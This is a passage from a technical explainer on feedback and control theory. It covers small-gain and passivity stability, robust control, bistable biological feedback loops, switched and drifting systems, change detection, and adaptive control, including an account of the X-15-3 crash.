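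The remainder can also be nonlinear. Suppose the heater's dial moves in equal clicks, starting from off, and the heater runs at the setting nearest to 1.8 kilowatts per missing degree. The rounding error is never larger than the intended power, so the remainder has a gain of at most 1.8. The product of the gains is then at most 0.9, so the temperature stays bounded. Zames calls the general form of this idea conicity, which means bounding how far a part's output strays from some central multiple of its input.

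The derivation above starts every part at rest, whereas a real room may start warm. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) generalised the small-gain theorem with a notion of stability that makes the effect of the starting state explicit. Marquez and Chen derived a different condition, the large gain theorem, from the smallest factor by which a part can change a signal. The small-gain test is less conservative when the engineer knows only a limit on a part's gain. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves that a modified form of the condition is both necessary and sufficient for a system to stay stable under a whole class of perturbations. If that condition fails, at least one perturbation in the class can make the system unstable.

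### Passivity

Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) rank the small-gain theorem and the passivity theorem among the most important results on the stability of interconnected systems. Passivity, which Zames calls positivity in his title, replaces the small-gain theorem's limit on size with a limit on energy. A part is passive if, starting from rest, it can never give out more energy than it has taken in. "Energy" here means the running total of input times output, which need not be physical energy.

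Consider the room in continuous time, with a thermostat that adjusts the heater at every instant. Let the temperature change at the rate −ax + bu, where a and b are positive numbers, and define the stored energy as x²/2b. By the chain rule, the stored energy changes at the rate

ux − (a/b)x².

The room's stored energy can't grow faster than ux, the rate at which the heater supplies it, so the room is passive. If the target is zero and the thermostat sets u = −Kx with a positive K, the supply rate becomes −Kx². This is negative whenever the room is away from its target, so the stored energy shrinks. The argument holds for every positive K, including values a thousand times larger than the small-gain test allows.

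The general theorem is that if two passive parts oppose each other in a feedback loop, and at least one of them dissipates enough energy, the loop is stable no matter how large their gains are. An engineer can apply it to parts whose gains nobody has measured, provided their physics rules out a hidden source of energy.

The continuous-time room has no upper limit on K, but the room with periodic readings had a limit of 3.8. Between readings, the heater runs at a power chosen for a temperature that has since changed. If K is large, the heater keeps heating after the room has passed its target, and the delay adds energy to the loop. A passivity proof that neglects such a delay can therefore be wrong even if the rest of the model is exact.

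### One proof for a set of mappings

Nobody knows a real room's coefficients exactly, so engineers using robust control prove stability for a set of mappings that they believe includes the true one. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, a chapter summary from a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, distinguishes uncertainty about a model's coefficients from uncertainty about behaviour that the model leaves out.

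Uncertain coefficients are easy to handle in the room. Suppose the fraction of warmth it keeps lies anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, and the effect of a kilowatt over one step lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 degrees. For a given K, the loop multiplier and the settling temperature take their extreme values at the corners of this range, so four cases are enough to check K = 2 for all the rooms in it:

| Warmth kept | Degrees per kilowatt per step | Highest stable K | Loop multiplier at K = 2 | Room settles at |
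|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.75 | 0.1 | 0.889 of target |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.17 | −0.3 | 0.923 of target |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.00 | −0.2 | 0.667 of target |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.67 | −0.6 | 0.750 of target |

Every room in the set settles, which engineers call robust stability, but this does not guarantee that each settles close enough to the target. Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, has students check stability for all the systems in the set before checking whether they all meet the performance specifications. An occupant satisfied with two thirds of the target would accept K = 2 here, but one who insists on 0.9 of the target would have to reject it, even though every loop in the set is stable.

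Engineers have no equation for behaviour missing from the model, so they represent it with an uncertainty block, which *The language of control theory* defines as a bounded set of functions instead of a single one. Suppose the thermometer reading is the model's temperature plus an error that depends in some unknown way on the heater's power. The unknown part then sits in its own loop, in which heater power produces an error, the error shifts the reading, and the thermostat responds by changing the heater power. The small-gain theorem proves this loop stable if the gain of the unknown part, multiplied by the gain from reading error to heater power, is less than one.

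For the room with K = 2, that second gain depends strongly on how fast the error varies. If the reading stays one degree too high, the thermostat lowers the power, then restores most of it as the room cools, so the heater ends up only 0.18 kilowatts lower. If the error alternates between one degree too high and one too low at every step, the room temperature can't keep up, and the heater's power swings by 4.2 kilowatts either way. If the unknown part is linear and time-invariant, an engineer can run the test at each frequency separately. The loop tolerates a steady error of up to 1/0.18, or 5.5 degrees per kilowatt, but only 0.24 degrees per kilowatt when the error alternates at every step.

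This explains why the open window did so little harm. It reduces the steady gain by 3.75 degrees per kilowatt, which is within the 5.5 the loop can tolerate, and it barely changes the response to rapidly alternating heat. The model can be badly wrong about slow changes because the thermostat corrects slow errors, but it has to be much more accurate about fast changes.

Engineers can sometimes test a loop's stability from measurements, without using its equation. They break the loop, send sine waves of different frequencies through it, and record how strongly and how late each wave comes back. Harry Nyquist's criterion uses these recordings to determine whether the closed loop will be stable. The criterion applies to linear, time-invariant loops. *A Frequency-Domain Condition for the Stability of Feedback Systems Containing a Single Time-Varying Nonlinear Element*, a Bell Labs paper, recommends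 it even for systems too complicated to analyse accurately.

### Finding rest points from a measured curve

The loops so far have one resting state, such as the temperature a thermostat restores, but some loops have several. A living cell can hold a protein at either a low or a high level and stay at whichever it reaches. Biologists call such a system bistable. The feedback in these systems is usually positive, meaning that more output leads to more input, so neither a thermostat's corrections nor the small-gain theorem explains where they settle.

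*Detection of multistability, bifurcations, and hysteresis in a large class of biological positive-feedback systems* (Angeli, Ferrell and Sontag, 2004) showed how to find a system's resting states by studying it with its feedback blocked. The experimenter opens the loop, holds the input at a constant value u, waits for the output to settle and records it. Repeating this for many values of u gives a steady response curve, f(u). The experimenter then draws the feedback as a line on the same graph. If the closed loop feeds the output straight back as the input, the line is y = u, and the loop can rest only where the curve meets the line.

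Take the curve

f(u) = 10u²/(16 + u²),

which is S-shaped: flat near zero, steep in the middle, and levelling off towards 10. It meets the line where u = f(u). One solution is u = 0. For the others, dividing by u and rearranging gives u² − 10u + 16 = 0, which has the solutions 2 and 8.

The loop can stay at one of these points if the curve's slope there is less than the line's slope, which is 1. The curve's slope is 320u/(16 + u²)², which is 0 at u = 0, 1.6 at u = 2 and 0.4 at u = 8, so only 0 and 8 are stable, and 2 is the threshold between them. If the input rises from 2 to 2.1, the output settles at 2.16. Feeding that back gives 2.26, and the loop keeps climbing until it approaches 8. If the input falls from 2 to 1.9, the output settles at 1.84, on its way to 0. If the input rises from 8 to 8.1, the output settles at 8.04, closer to 8.

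The number of resting states depends on the strength of the feedback. If the loop feeds back v times the output, the line becomes y = u/v. For v below 0.8, this line no longer crosses the upper part of the curve, and the only resting state is at zero. Angeli, Ferrell and Sontag proved that an S-shaped curve guarantees bistability for some range of feedback strengths if the system is monotone when its feedback is blocked.

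That proviso is needed because the step-by-step argument assumed that the output settles before it returns as input. In a real loop, the output feeds back continuously while the parts inside are still changing. In *Multi-Stability in Monotone Input/Output Systems*, a companion theory paper, Angeli and Sontag proved that the slope test is still valid under certain conditions.

With the loop open, each constant input must lead to a single resting state from any starting point. The system must also be monotone, or order-preserving, meaning that if one copy starts at least as high as another and always receives at least as much input, it stays at least as high. ("High" can mean a low value for some variables, if that convention is fixed in advance.) The closed loop must preserve order in a stricter sense and stay bounded, and the curve must cross the feedback line instead of just touching it.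 The loop then converges from almost every starting state to a resting state where the curve's slope is below 1.

Monotonicity can be checked from the signs of the effects between variables, without a full set of equations. The check uses a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first affects the second, marked plus if it pushes the second up and minus if it pushes it down. If any effect changes sign from one condition to another, the test does not apply. Otherwise, the system is monotone, after reversing the signs of some variables if necessary, exactly when no closed path in the diagram has an odd number of minus signs, ignoring the direction of the arrows. If every variable also lies on a route along the arrows from the input to the output, the closed loop preserves order strictly.

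Two genes that suppress each other pass this test because their loop has two minus signs. Angeli and Sontag use such a pair as one of their two examples. The other is a protein that an enzyme converts step by step through seven forms, the last of which activates the enzyme. The protein's steady response curve meets the feedback line three times. Angeli and Sontag simulated the closed loop from six starting mixtures of the first and last forms, and every run ended at one of the two resting states they had predicted to be stable from the slopes.

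They also showed what happens without monotonicity, using a model of predators and prey. More prey means more predators, but more predators means fewer prey, so the loop has a single minus sign. The model still has a rising steady response curve, which crosses the feedback line at three points. Two of the crossings have slopes below 1 and so pass the slope test for stability, but neither is stable. In the simulation, the populations rise and fall in a repeating cycle. The steady response curve doesn't show this cycle because each point on it gives only where the open-loop system ends up, not how it gets there.

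In their 2004 paper, Angeli, Ferrell and Sontag applied the method to two systems that biologists had recently studied in experiments. The first has two variables: Cdc2, a protein that drives a cell into division, and Wee1, an enzyme that restrains Cdc2 and that Cdc2 inhibits. The second is a cascade of enzymes called MAP kinases, which they modeled with five variables. *Structurally robust biological networks* describes the version found in the egg cells of the frog *Xenopus*, in which a protein called Mos activates the enzyme MEK, MEK activates the enzyme p42, and active p42 promotes the production of more Mos. Ferrell (2002) had already reviewed evidence that this pathway, and a related one built around the enzyme JNK, respond bistably in those cells.

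*Crosstalk and Signaling Switches in Mitogen-Activated Protein Kinase Cascades* later applied the method to a model of the JNK pathway. It reports that the pathway is bistable over a wide range of feedback strengths, and attributes this to the S-shape of the curve rather than to the exact reaction rates. Simplified cascades without negative feedback meet the method's conditions, but adding negative feedback can violate those conditions. Properties other than monotonicity can also make such predictions possible. In *A new mechanism for bistability in chemical reaction networks*, Angeli predicts multiple resting states from steady response curves for systems with what he calls counter-clockwise input-output dynamics, also using a MAP kinase model as an illustration.

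The method suits biology. According to Sontag, in *Molecular Systems Biology and Control*, biologists often know which molecule activates or inhibits which, but they can rarely establish the exact form of a reaction or its rate, and enzyme concentrations differ even between cells of the same type. Biologists can often measure the steady response curve, which pharmacologists call a dose-response curve. Together, this black-box measurement and a diagram of signs can establish what neither could alone. The experimenter must assume that blocking the feedback leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

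### Models that look alike until the loop closes

Engineers usually judge a model by comparing its output with the real system's output for the same input. Åström warned that this comparison can mislead when the model is going to be used inside a feedback loop. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through his three examples, which come from his textbook with Murray:

P1 = 100/(s + 1)
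P2 = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)
P3 = 100/(s − 1)

These are transfer functions, in which multiplying by s means taking the rate of change. In P1, the output y changes at the rate −y + 100u, where u is the input. Under a constant input of 1, y rises toward 100, with most of the rise in the first few seconds. P2 is the same system with two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each. The two responses look almost identical in JuliaControl's six-second plot, and with noise in the data it would be very hard to tell which system produced it.

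When the feedback rule u = r − y connects each output to its input, P1's output changes at the rate −101y + 100r. It is stable and settles at 100/101, or 0.990, of the target, with a time constant of about a hundredth of a second. P2 becomes unstable under the same rule. Its output swings above and below the target about seven times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every half second.

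Feedback makes the difference because it speeds the system up. P1 takes about a second to respond without feedback, so a lag of 0.025 seconds is negligible. Feedback cuts the response time to a hundredth of a second, which is shorter than the lag, so the correction arrives late and pushes the output further from the target. Lowering the feedback gain from 1 to 0.2 slows the loop and stabilises P2 with a comfortable margin, but its output then settles at only 0.952 of the target.

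The heated room can fail in the same way. If the thermostat receives each thermometer reading one step late, someone who switches the heater on and watches the temperature will see the usual curve, shifted by one step. But the highest stable K drops from 3.8 to 2. A thermostat with K = 3, which would settle the temperature within a few steps in the original room, now produces swings that grow by 22% each step.

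The open-loop behaviour of P3 is misleading in the opposite direction, because it looks very different from that of P1 even though the two systems behave almost identically with feedback. The output of P3 changes at the rate y + 100u, so without feedback any small output grows without limit, while P1 returns to rest. With the feedback rule, the output of P3 changes at the rate −99y + 100r, against −101y + 100r for P1. P3 settles at 1.010 of the target and P1 at 0.990, at practically the same speed. The feedback is so strong that it hardly matters whether the system would have decayed or grown by itself.

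A measure of model error therefore has to account for the feedback loop. A common open-loop measure, the largest gain of the difference between two systems, is 4.8 for P1 and P2 and infinite for P1 and P3, so it ranks P2 as closer to P1 even though P3 behaves more like P1 under feedback. The ν-gap, or Vinnicombe metric, compares how systems behave in a loop, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.888 for P1 and P2, and 0.020 for P1 and P3. According to JuliaControl, a controller that stabilises the model with a certain margin, defined on the same scale, is also guaranteed to stabilise every system whose ν-gap from the model is no larger than that margin.

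How often engineers meet a system like P2 in practice is debatable. Recht (2026), in *Small World Models*, notes from a graduate course on feedback, doubts that Åström's example points to a widespread problem. He thinks most small robotics projects don't need sophisticated robust control, though complex aerospace systems do. He still concludes from the example that anyone building a model for use in a loop needs to find out about any delay or noise between the control signal and the resulting action.

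That affects how they collect the data. JuliaControl's simulated test of P1 applies a constant input and takes a reading every tenth of a second. That rate gives fewer than two readings per cycle for an oscillation of seven cycles per second, and a constant input hardly excites the system at that frequency. An engineer who plans to close the loop with a feedback gain of 1 should vary the input at about seven cycles per second during the test and take readings often enough to measure how far the output lags behind the input.

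## When the mapping drifts or switches

A change in the mapping can make a stable controller unstable. With its thermostat at K = 2 and a target of 10 degrees, the heated room has a loop multiplier of −0.1 and settles at 9.09 degrees. The owner then installs a heater that delivers three times as much heat at the same setting. This raises the input coefficient from 0.5 to 1.5, so the multiplier becomes 0.9 − 1.5 × 2 = −2.1, and every disturbance changes sign and more than doubles at each step. If the new unit can cool as well as heat, the next readings are 10.91, 7.09, 15.11 and −1.73 degrees. If it can only heat, the temperature stays between 9 and 11.1 degrees but never settles.

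The same thermostat could handle an open window, which mainly changed the room's slow response. The new heater changes the response within a single step. For heat that alternates at every step, it adds a model error of 0.53 degrees per kilowatt, more than twice the 0.24 the loop can tolerate. The highest stable K falls from 3.8 to 1.27.

A designer who expected changes might list every condition the room could be in and test the loop in each one. This works for the room because it has only one state variable. Each step multiplies a disturbance by a single number, and a product of numbers between −0.9 and 0.9 shrinks whatever their order. Opening and shutting the window switches the multiplier between −0.4 and −0.1, so disturbances die out however often people do it. In systems with more than one state variable, testing each condition separately does not guarantee that disturbances will shrink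 when the conditions switch.

### Stable at every moment, unstable over time

Here are two rules for a system with two state variables, written as tables of coefficients:

A1 = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and A2 = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

Rule A1 sets the first variable to twice the second, and the second to zero. Rule A2 sets the second variable to twice the first, and the first to zero. Applying either rule twice in a row brings any state to zero. But alternating the rules from (0, 1), beginning with A1, gives the states (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 16). The second variable quadruples every two steps.

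Engineers call checking each rule separately a frozen-time test. For a system with several variables, this means checking the eigenvalues of the table, which serve the same purpose as the loop multiplier. All the eigenvalues of A1 and A2 are zero, the best possible result. The test misses the danger because it covers only what eventually happens to a disturbance under one unchanging rule. Each rule here doubles part of the state and removes it one step later, but the switch comes before the removal.

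Gradual change can also destabilize a system that would be stable if its mechanism stayed fixed. One example is a continuous-time system that pushes its state outward along one direction at a rate of 0.5 per second, pulls it inward along the perpendicular direction at a rate of 1 per second, and turns it clockwise at one radian per second. If the two directions stay fixed, the state passes through both, the inward pull outweighs the outward push, and disturbances fade. If the directions also turn clockwise at one radian per second, a state that starts on the outward direction stays on it and doubles in size every 1.4 seconds. If they turn slower than 0.29 radians per second, or one turn in 21 seconds, the state still passes through both directions often enough for the system to be stable. Above 1.71 radians per second, the directions overtake the state and the system is stable again. The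 system's eigenvalues are the same at every moment in all these cases.

Frozen-time tests can also classify a stable system as unstable. Suppose the room alternates between its old and new heaters at each step, with K = 2 throughout. Every two steps multiply a disturbance by −0.1 × −2.1, or 0.21, so it dies away quickly even though one of the heaters would make the loop unstable if used alone.

### Slow drift and infrequent switching

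In 1969 Charles Desoer gave explicit conditions under which the frozen-time test is enough: the coefficients stay bounded, every frozen system decays at some fixed rate or faster, and the coefficients change slowly enough.

An energy argument explains why slowness helps. Let the state x change at the rate A(t)x. Each frozen system has a stored energy xᵀPx, a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables, in which the table of weights P solves AᵀP + PA = −I. While A stays fixed, this energy falls at the rate |x|², the squared size of the state. When A drifts, the right weights drift with it, and the energy changes at the rate

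−|x|² + xᵀṖx,

where Ṗ is the rate of change of P. The energy keeps falling if the size of Ṗ stays below 1 by some margin. For the system with turning directions, this argument guarantees stability up to 0.16 radians per second, about half the true limit of 0.29. Systems that settle sluggishly, or that amplify disturbances before damping them, have large weights and tolerate only slower drift.

*Instability of slowly varying systems* (1972) gives a corresponding result for instability. If the frozen systems always contain a growing component, no rate of growth or decay comes close to zero, and the variation is slow enough, the state grows without bound. Slow drift therefore makes the frozen-time test reliable for both stability and instability. But the condition applies to future drift, and a year of data showing slow changes in the coefficients cannot guarantee that they will change slowly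 next year.

Switches are abrupt however rare they are, so they need a different condition. In 1999 Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching among stable linear systems gives a stable system if the switches are far enough apart on average. Earlier work had required a minimum gap, called the dwell time, between any two switches. Their condition limits the number of switches in any period of length T to

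N₀ + T/τ,

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for bursts.

To illustrate the energy argument, suppose each system's stored energy halves every hour while that system is active, and switching from one system's weights to another's can at most quadruple it. With two hours between switches, the decay just offsets the largest possible increase. With an average of three hours between switches and a chatter bound of five, a rapid burst of five switches may multiply the energy by up to 1,024, but the energy bound still halves every three hours in the long run. For the rules A1 and A2, a dwell time of two steps is enough, because either rule reaches zero within two steps.

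The theorem requires all the systems to decay with a common margin and to come from a closed and bounded set. Hespanha and Morse extend it to nonlinear systems if a single factor limits the change in energy at every switch. They warn that this condition may exclude some systems. To calculate the dwell time, an engineer has to know the systems well enough to compute that factor and the margin. Someone who has recorded the room only with its old heater cannot compute them for a heater not yet installed.

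### Following a drift

When the controller no longer suits the room, as with the new heater, somebody has to update the model, even if changes are slow or infrequent. The simplest way is to give old readings less weight than new ones.

Suppose an engineer measures the room's steady gain once a day, with random errors of variance σ², while the true gain drifts by d each day. Each day she updates her estimate to λ times the old estimate plus 1 − λ times the new measurement, where λ, the forgetting factor, is between 0 and 1. A measurement made j days ago has weight (1 − λ)λʲ, so the estimate depends mainly on about the last 1/(1 − λ) measurements.

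Squaring the weights and adding them gives the variance of the estimate, σ²(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). The average age of the data is λ/(1 − λ) days, so the estimate trails the true gain by dλ/(1 − λ). The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this lag. With σ = 1 and d = 0.01:

| Forgetting factor λ | Variance | Lag | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
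| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.115 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.010 | 0.333 |

With λ = 0.99, the estimate is smooth but almost a whole unit out of date. Lowering λ to 0.5 makes it current, but it is then based on about two measurements. The best choice of λ is close to 0.93, with an error of 0.054.

If the gain were constant, the engineer could bring the error arbitrarily close to zero by taking more measurements and raising λ. With drift, the error has a minimum above zero that more measurements can't reduce. If the drift becomes eight times faster, the best λ falls to about 0.75 and the minimum error rises to 0.20. Keeping λ at 0.92 would give an error of 0.89. To choose λ well, she needs a rough estimate of how fast the gain drifts, which has to come from the same noisy measurements or from knowledge of the heater.

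Forgetting also makes continued excitation necessary. Recursive least squares applies the same weighting to several coefficients, multiplying each past squared error by λ for every step of its age. If the heater stays off for 100 steps, a program tracking its effect with λ = 0.92 keeps only about a four-thousandth of its information about the heater. When the heater comes on again, the new estimate depends almost entirely on the first reading, including any thermometer error. A controller using this estimate may then make a large, unjustified correction. Engineers can avoid this by suspending the forgetting while the input varies too little to be informative.

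### Noticing a sudden change

Exponential forgetting is a poor response to a jump. With λ = 0.92, the estimate takes 28 steps to close 90% of the gap. It is often better to detect the jump, discard the older data and refit the model.

The standard detector is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. If prediction errors, measured in standard deviations, average zero before the change and one after it, the detector adds the latest error minus 0.5 to a running sum at each step, and resets the sum to zero if it would become negative. Errors of 0.3, 1.4, 0.8, −0.2 and 1.9 give sums of 0, 0.9, 1.2, 0.5 and 1.9. Before the change, the sum tends to fall by half a unit per step, so it keeps returning to zero. Afterwards, it tends to rise by half a unit per step until it passes a threshold and triggers an alarm.

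A low threshold gives quick detection and many false alarms. In 1971 Gary Lorden established the best possible exchange rate between them. Among all detectors with an average of γ observations between false alarms, the average delay in the worst case is at least about

ln γ / I

when γ is large, and CUSUM achieves this. Here I is the average evidence for the change that one observation provides after it has happened, which for normally distributed errors and a shift of δ standard deviations is δ²/2. For a shift of one standard deviation and one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the delay is 6.91/0.5, or about 14 observations. The formula keeps only the term that dominates when false alarms are very rare. A closer calculation for CUSUM at this false-alarm rate gives between 10 and 11.

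Reducing false alarms to one per million only doubles the formula's delay, but small changes take much longer to detect. A shift of half a standard deviation takes four times as long as a shift of one standard deviation. For a tenth of a standard deviation, the formula gives about 1,400 observations, longer than the average wait for a false alarm. Even a small shift can matter a great deal if the controller is near the edge of its stable range.

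The new heater is easy to detect. With the room at 9.09 degrees and the heater at 1.82 kilowatts, the old model predicts that the room will stay at 9.09 degrees, but the thermometer then shows 10.91. The alarm can't identify how the mapping has changed, because the reading fits two different rooms equally well: one that keeps 0.9 of its warmth and gains 1.5 degrees per kilowatt, and one that keeps 1.1 times its warmth and still gains 0.5 degrees per kilowatt. K = 2 is dangerous in the first room, but in the second it gives a multiplier of 0.1 and the thermostat should stay as it is.

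One more reading settles the matter. With the room at 10.91 degrees, the thermostat asks for 1.82 kilowatts of cooling, and the temperature drops to 7.09. The two readings give

9.09a + 1.82b = 10.91
10.91a − 1.82b = 7.09.

Adding the equations gives 20a = 18, so a = 0.9 and b = 1.5. The engineer can then set K to 0.6, which makes the loop multiplier zero. The instability produced enough variation in the data to identify the loop, but the swing grew more than fourfold over those two steps. If the readings were noisy, the engineer would need more of them, and the swings would keep growing in the meantime.

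If the engineer knows the possible conditions beforehand, she can prepare a model and a controller for each and let a supervisor choose among them. Hespanha and Morse analyse a supervisor that keeps a running total of each model's squared errors, with exponential forgetting. It switches controllers only when another model's total is smaller by a set margin. With four models, a margin of 50% and totals that fade by 2% a second, they show that switches come at least five seconds apart on average, apart from a limited number of extra switches. Faster forgetting lets the supervisor change its choice sooner, but it also shortens the average time between switches (the dwell time), on which the stability proof depends. Their analysis assumes that the process is unknown but fixed and that switching comes from the search for the right controller. The theorem doesn't cover a process that keeps changing.

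### Controllers that retune themselves

Adaptive controllers do this kind of updating automatically. Ashby devised a small machine whose structure varies, now known as the Ashby Box. In *Learning the Ashby Box*, Cretu (2019) synthesised a controller for such machines and concluded that, to keep control, the controller must be able to take apart and rebuild its own function as it interacts with the machine.

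Engineers had an early practical reason to try adaptive control in aircraft, because the effect of a control surface varies greatly with speed and altitude. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that first flew in 1959, made nearly 200 successful flights. One of the three X-15s, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reconstructs how it worked.

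The MH-96 controller compared the aircraft's measured rates of pitch, roll and yaw with the desired rates and fed back the differences through adjustable gains. A filter detected oscillations in the controller's output at around half a cycle per second, where instability was likely to appear. The controller lowered the gain when these oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. It therefore kept the gains close to the highest values at which the aircraft was stable, without estimating the aircraft's mapping.

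This scheme didn't need accurate advance knowledge of the aerodynamics or a table of gains for different flight conditions. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as good as or better than the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. But the rule relied on a single sign of trouble and could respond only by raising or lowering a gain.

On November 15, 1967, the X-15-3 crashed and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. In Dydek and colleagues' account, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control during the climb. The aircraft's heading drifted, and at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet it pointed 15 degrees to the right of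 its path. It then entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was diving upside down, and the MH-96 began a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The surfaces on the two wings controlled both pitch and roll, so the failure meant that a command to pitch would also roll the aircraft. The simulated heading drifted to around 15 degrees, the aircraft left its planned path near the peak and began to spin, and the adaptive gains oscillated. The planned rocking of the wings was excessive in the real flight but not in the simulation. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, as the real one did, probably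 because the model left out the pilot's recovery techniques.

The simulation makes it plausible that a change the MH-96 could not adapt to contributed to the crash, but it does not establish what failed. Dydek and colleagues had no recorded data from the flight and inferred much of the sequence from radio transcripts. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and gives a broader explanation, in which failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. It also identifies oversights in the design of the human-machine interface. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the first electrical anomaly to an experiment on board.

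### Proofs, counterexamples and repairs

The MH-96 had no stability proof. By around 1980, control theorists had proofs for several adaptive controllers, which covered systems with unknown coefficients but assumed that the form of the equations was right. In 1985 Charles Rohrs and co-authors showed how much depended on that assumption. Their controller was designed for a system with one state variable, but the system they gave it was

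2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor adds two more state variables. It leaves the steady gain unchanged and settles in a fraction of a second, so a slow test would hardly reveal it. But with fixed feedback, the loop is unstable for any feedback gain above 17.

The controller adjusted two numbers, a multiplier on the target and a feedback gain that multiplied the measured output. With a constant target, the records determine only one combination of the two, just as a constant heater setting left a line of models that fitted the room. The update rule raised the feedback gain in proportion to the output times its excess over the desired output. A small, persistent oscillation in the measured output appears in both factors, so the product includes the oscillation's square, which is never negative. The feedback gain therefore rose slowly while the average output stayed on target.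 Once the gain was too high for the neglected dynamics, the loop became unstable.

Brian Anderson reviewed this and other failures of adaptive control theory in 2005, and how they were resolved. Engineers can limit the adjustable numbers, stop adjusting them when the error is no larger than the noise, or adapt slowly compared with the loop. They can also keep the input varying at frequencies where the model is reliable. These repairs make adaptation safer by using knowledge from outside the record, since somebody has to supply the limits, the size of the noise and the range of reliable frequencies.

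Dydek and colleagues designed a modern replacement for the MH-96 with several such features. It starts from conventional controllers designed for ten points along the planned flight path. The adaptive part compares the aircraft's behaviour with that of a reference model, allows for the known limits of the control surfaces and keeps its adjustable numbers within bounds. In the simulated failure that made the MH-96 lose control, the new controller completed the manoeuvre almost as well as it did without the failure. During that run, the control surfaces were at or near their limits for long periods.

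Dydek and colleagues conclude from this that all the X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. That goes well beyond a simulation of one failure. The new controller's equations include the failure they simulated, an unknown loss of control effectiveness, and the controller receives more measurements than the MH-96 did. The stability proof they cite, from Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, requires the commanded path to vary slowly enough. Dydek and colleagues are more cautious in their 2010 journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, which examines how the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

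Adaptive control is still used. According to NASA, the adaptive flight control system for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15. The adaptive part augments a conventional controller, and engineers examined it with several kinds of stability analysis and many simulated flights, including deliberately severe cases.

### When the mapping never stops changing

A mapping may also change so often that any estimate is out of date by the time a controller uses it. Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems*, examined what an algorithm can achieve then. They study linear systems

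x[t+1] = A[t]x[t] + B[t]u[t] + w[t],

in which the tables A[t] and B[t] may differ at every step and w[t] is a disturbance. The algorithm knows none of them in advance. It chooses an input, observes the next state and pays a cost.

Minasyan and colleagues judge the algorithm by its regret, which is its total cost minus that of the best policy in a fixed class, chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the algorithm's average cost eventually matches or beats that of the best policy. Earlier work had achieved this for unknown systems that do not change and for changing systems whose dynamics are known. They show that it is harder when the system is both unknown and changing.

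Disturbance-action policies set the input as a weighted sum of recent disturbances, disturbance-response policies use the states the system would have had with no control, and linear feedback policies use the actual states. For a fixed system, the first two classes are equivalent and can approximate any linear feedback policy arbitrarily closely. This is no longer true when the system changes. For each class, there are changing systems on which one of its policies has zero loss, while every policy in the other two classes has a loss that grows in proportion to the time horizon T.

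The lower bound covers disturbance-action and disturbance-response policies. The proof uses systems with no memory (A[t] = 0) whose input coefficients B[t] vary independently at random with total variance σ². For any algorithm and any σ up to 1/8, some disturbance-response policy has an expected total cost over T steps that is at least CσT lower than the algorithm's, where C is a fixed positive constant. The algorithm's average cost per step therefore stays above that of the best policy however long it runs.

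The problem is hard partly because these policies use information the algorithm does not have. To find the disturbance, the algorithm must subtract the effect of its own input from the state it observes, which it can't do exactly if that effect is unknown and differs at every step. A longer record lets it estimate the average coefficient more precisely, but not predict how the next coefficient will differ from that average.

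Their positive result applies when the mapping varies less. They define system variability, V, as the average squared distance between the mapping at each moment and its average over a period. Their algorithm works in short blocks. In a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3) of them, it applies random inputs to measure the mapping, and in the rest it controls the system using its latest estimate. Over any stretch of n steps, its regret against disturbance-response policies is at most of the order of

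n√V + T^(2/3),

leaving out constants and logarithms. In a run of a million steps, the algorithm experiments in 1% of the blocks. If the mapping never changes, the first term vanishes and the second is 10,000, small beside a million.

Because the bound holds for every stretch, the algorithm can also handle a few abrupt switches. A single switch halfway through the run makes V large over the whole run but almost zero within each half, so the algorithm does nearly as well in each half as the best policy for that half. But the second term does not shrink for short stretches, so in a run of a million steps, the bound gives no useful guarantee for a regime that lasts less than about 10,000 steps. Minasyan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can adapt well to stretches of every length at once in the underlying problem, which is to estimate a changing quantity when each measurement carries a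 penalty.

The lower bound does not settle the case of linear feedback policies. An algorithm can achieve regret that grows more slowly than T against feedback policies that use only the current state and that all stabilise the changing system, but it is impractical. Its regret grows as T^(7/8) with one state variable and one input, and as T^(29/30), barely slower than T, with four state variables and three inputs. Finding a nearly optimal policy of this kind is NP-hard even when all the changes and costs are known in advance, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

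All these guarantees require either that the effects of disturbances and inputs fade on their own or that the engineer already has a controller that stabilises the system. They also assume that the changes are fixed before the algorithm chooses its first input, so they do not cover a system that changes in response to its controller.

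## When new inputs or dormant processes begin to matter

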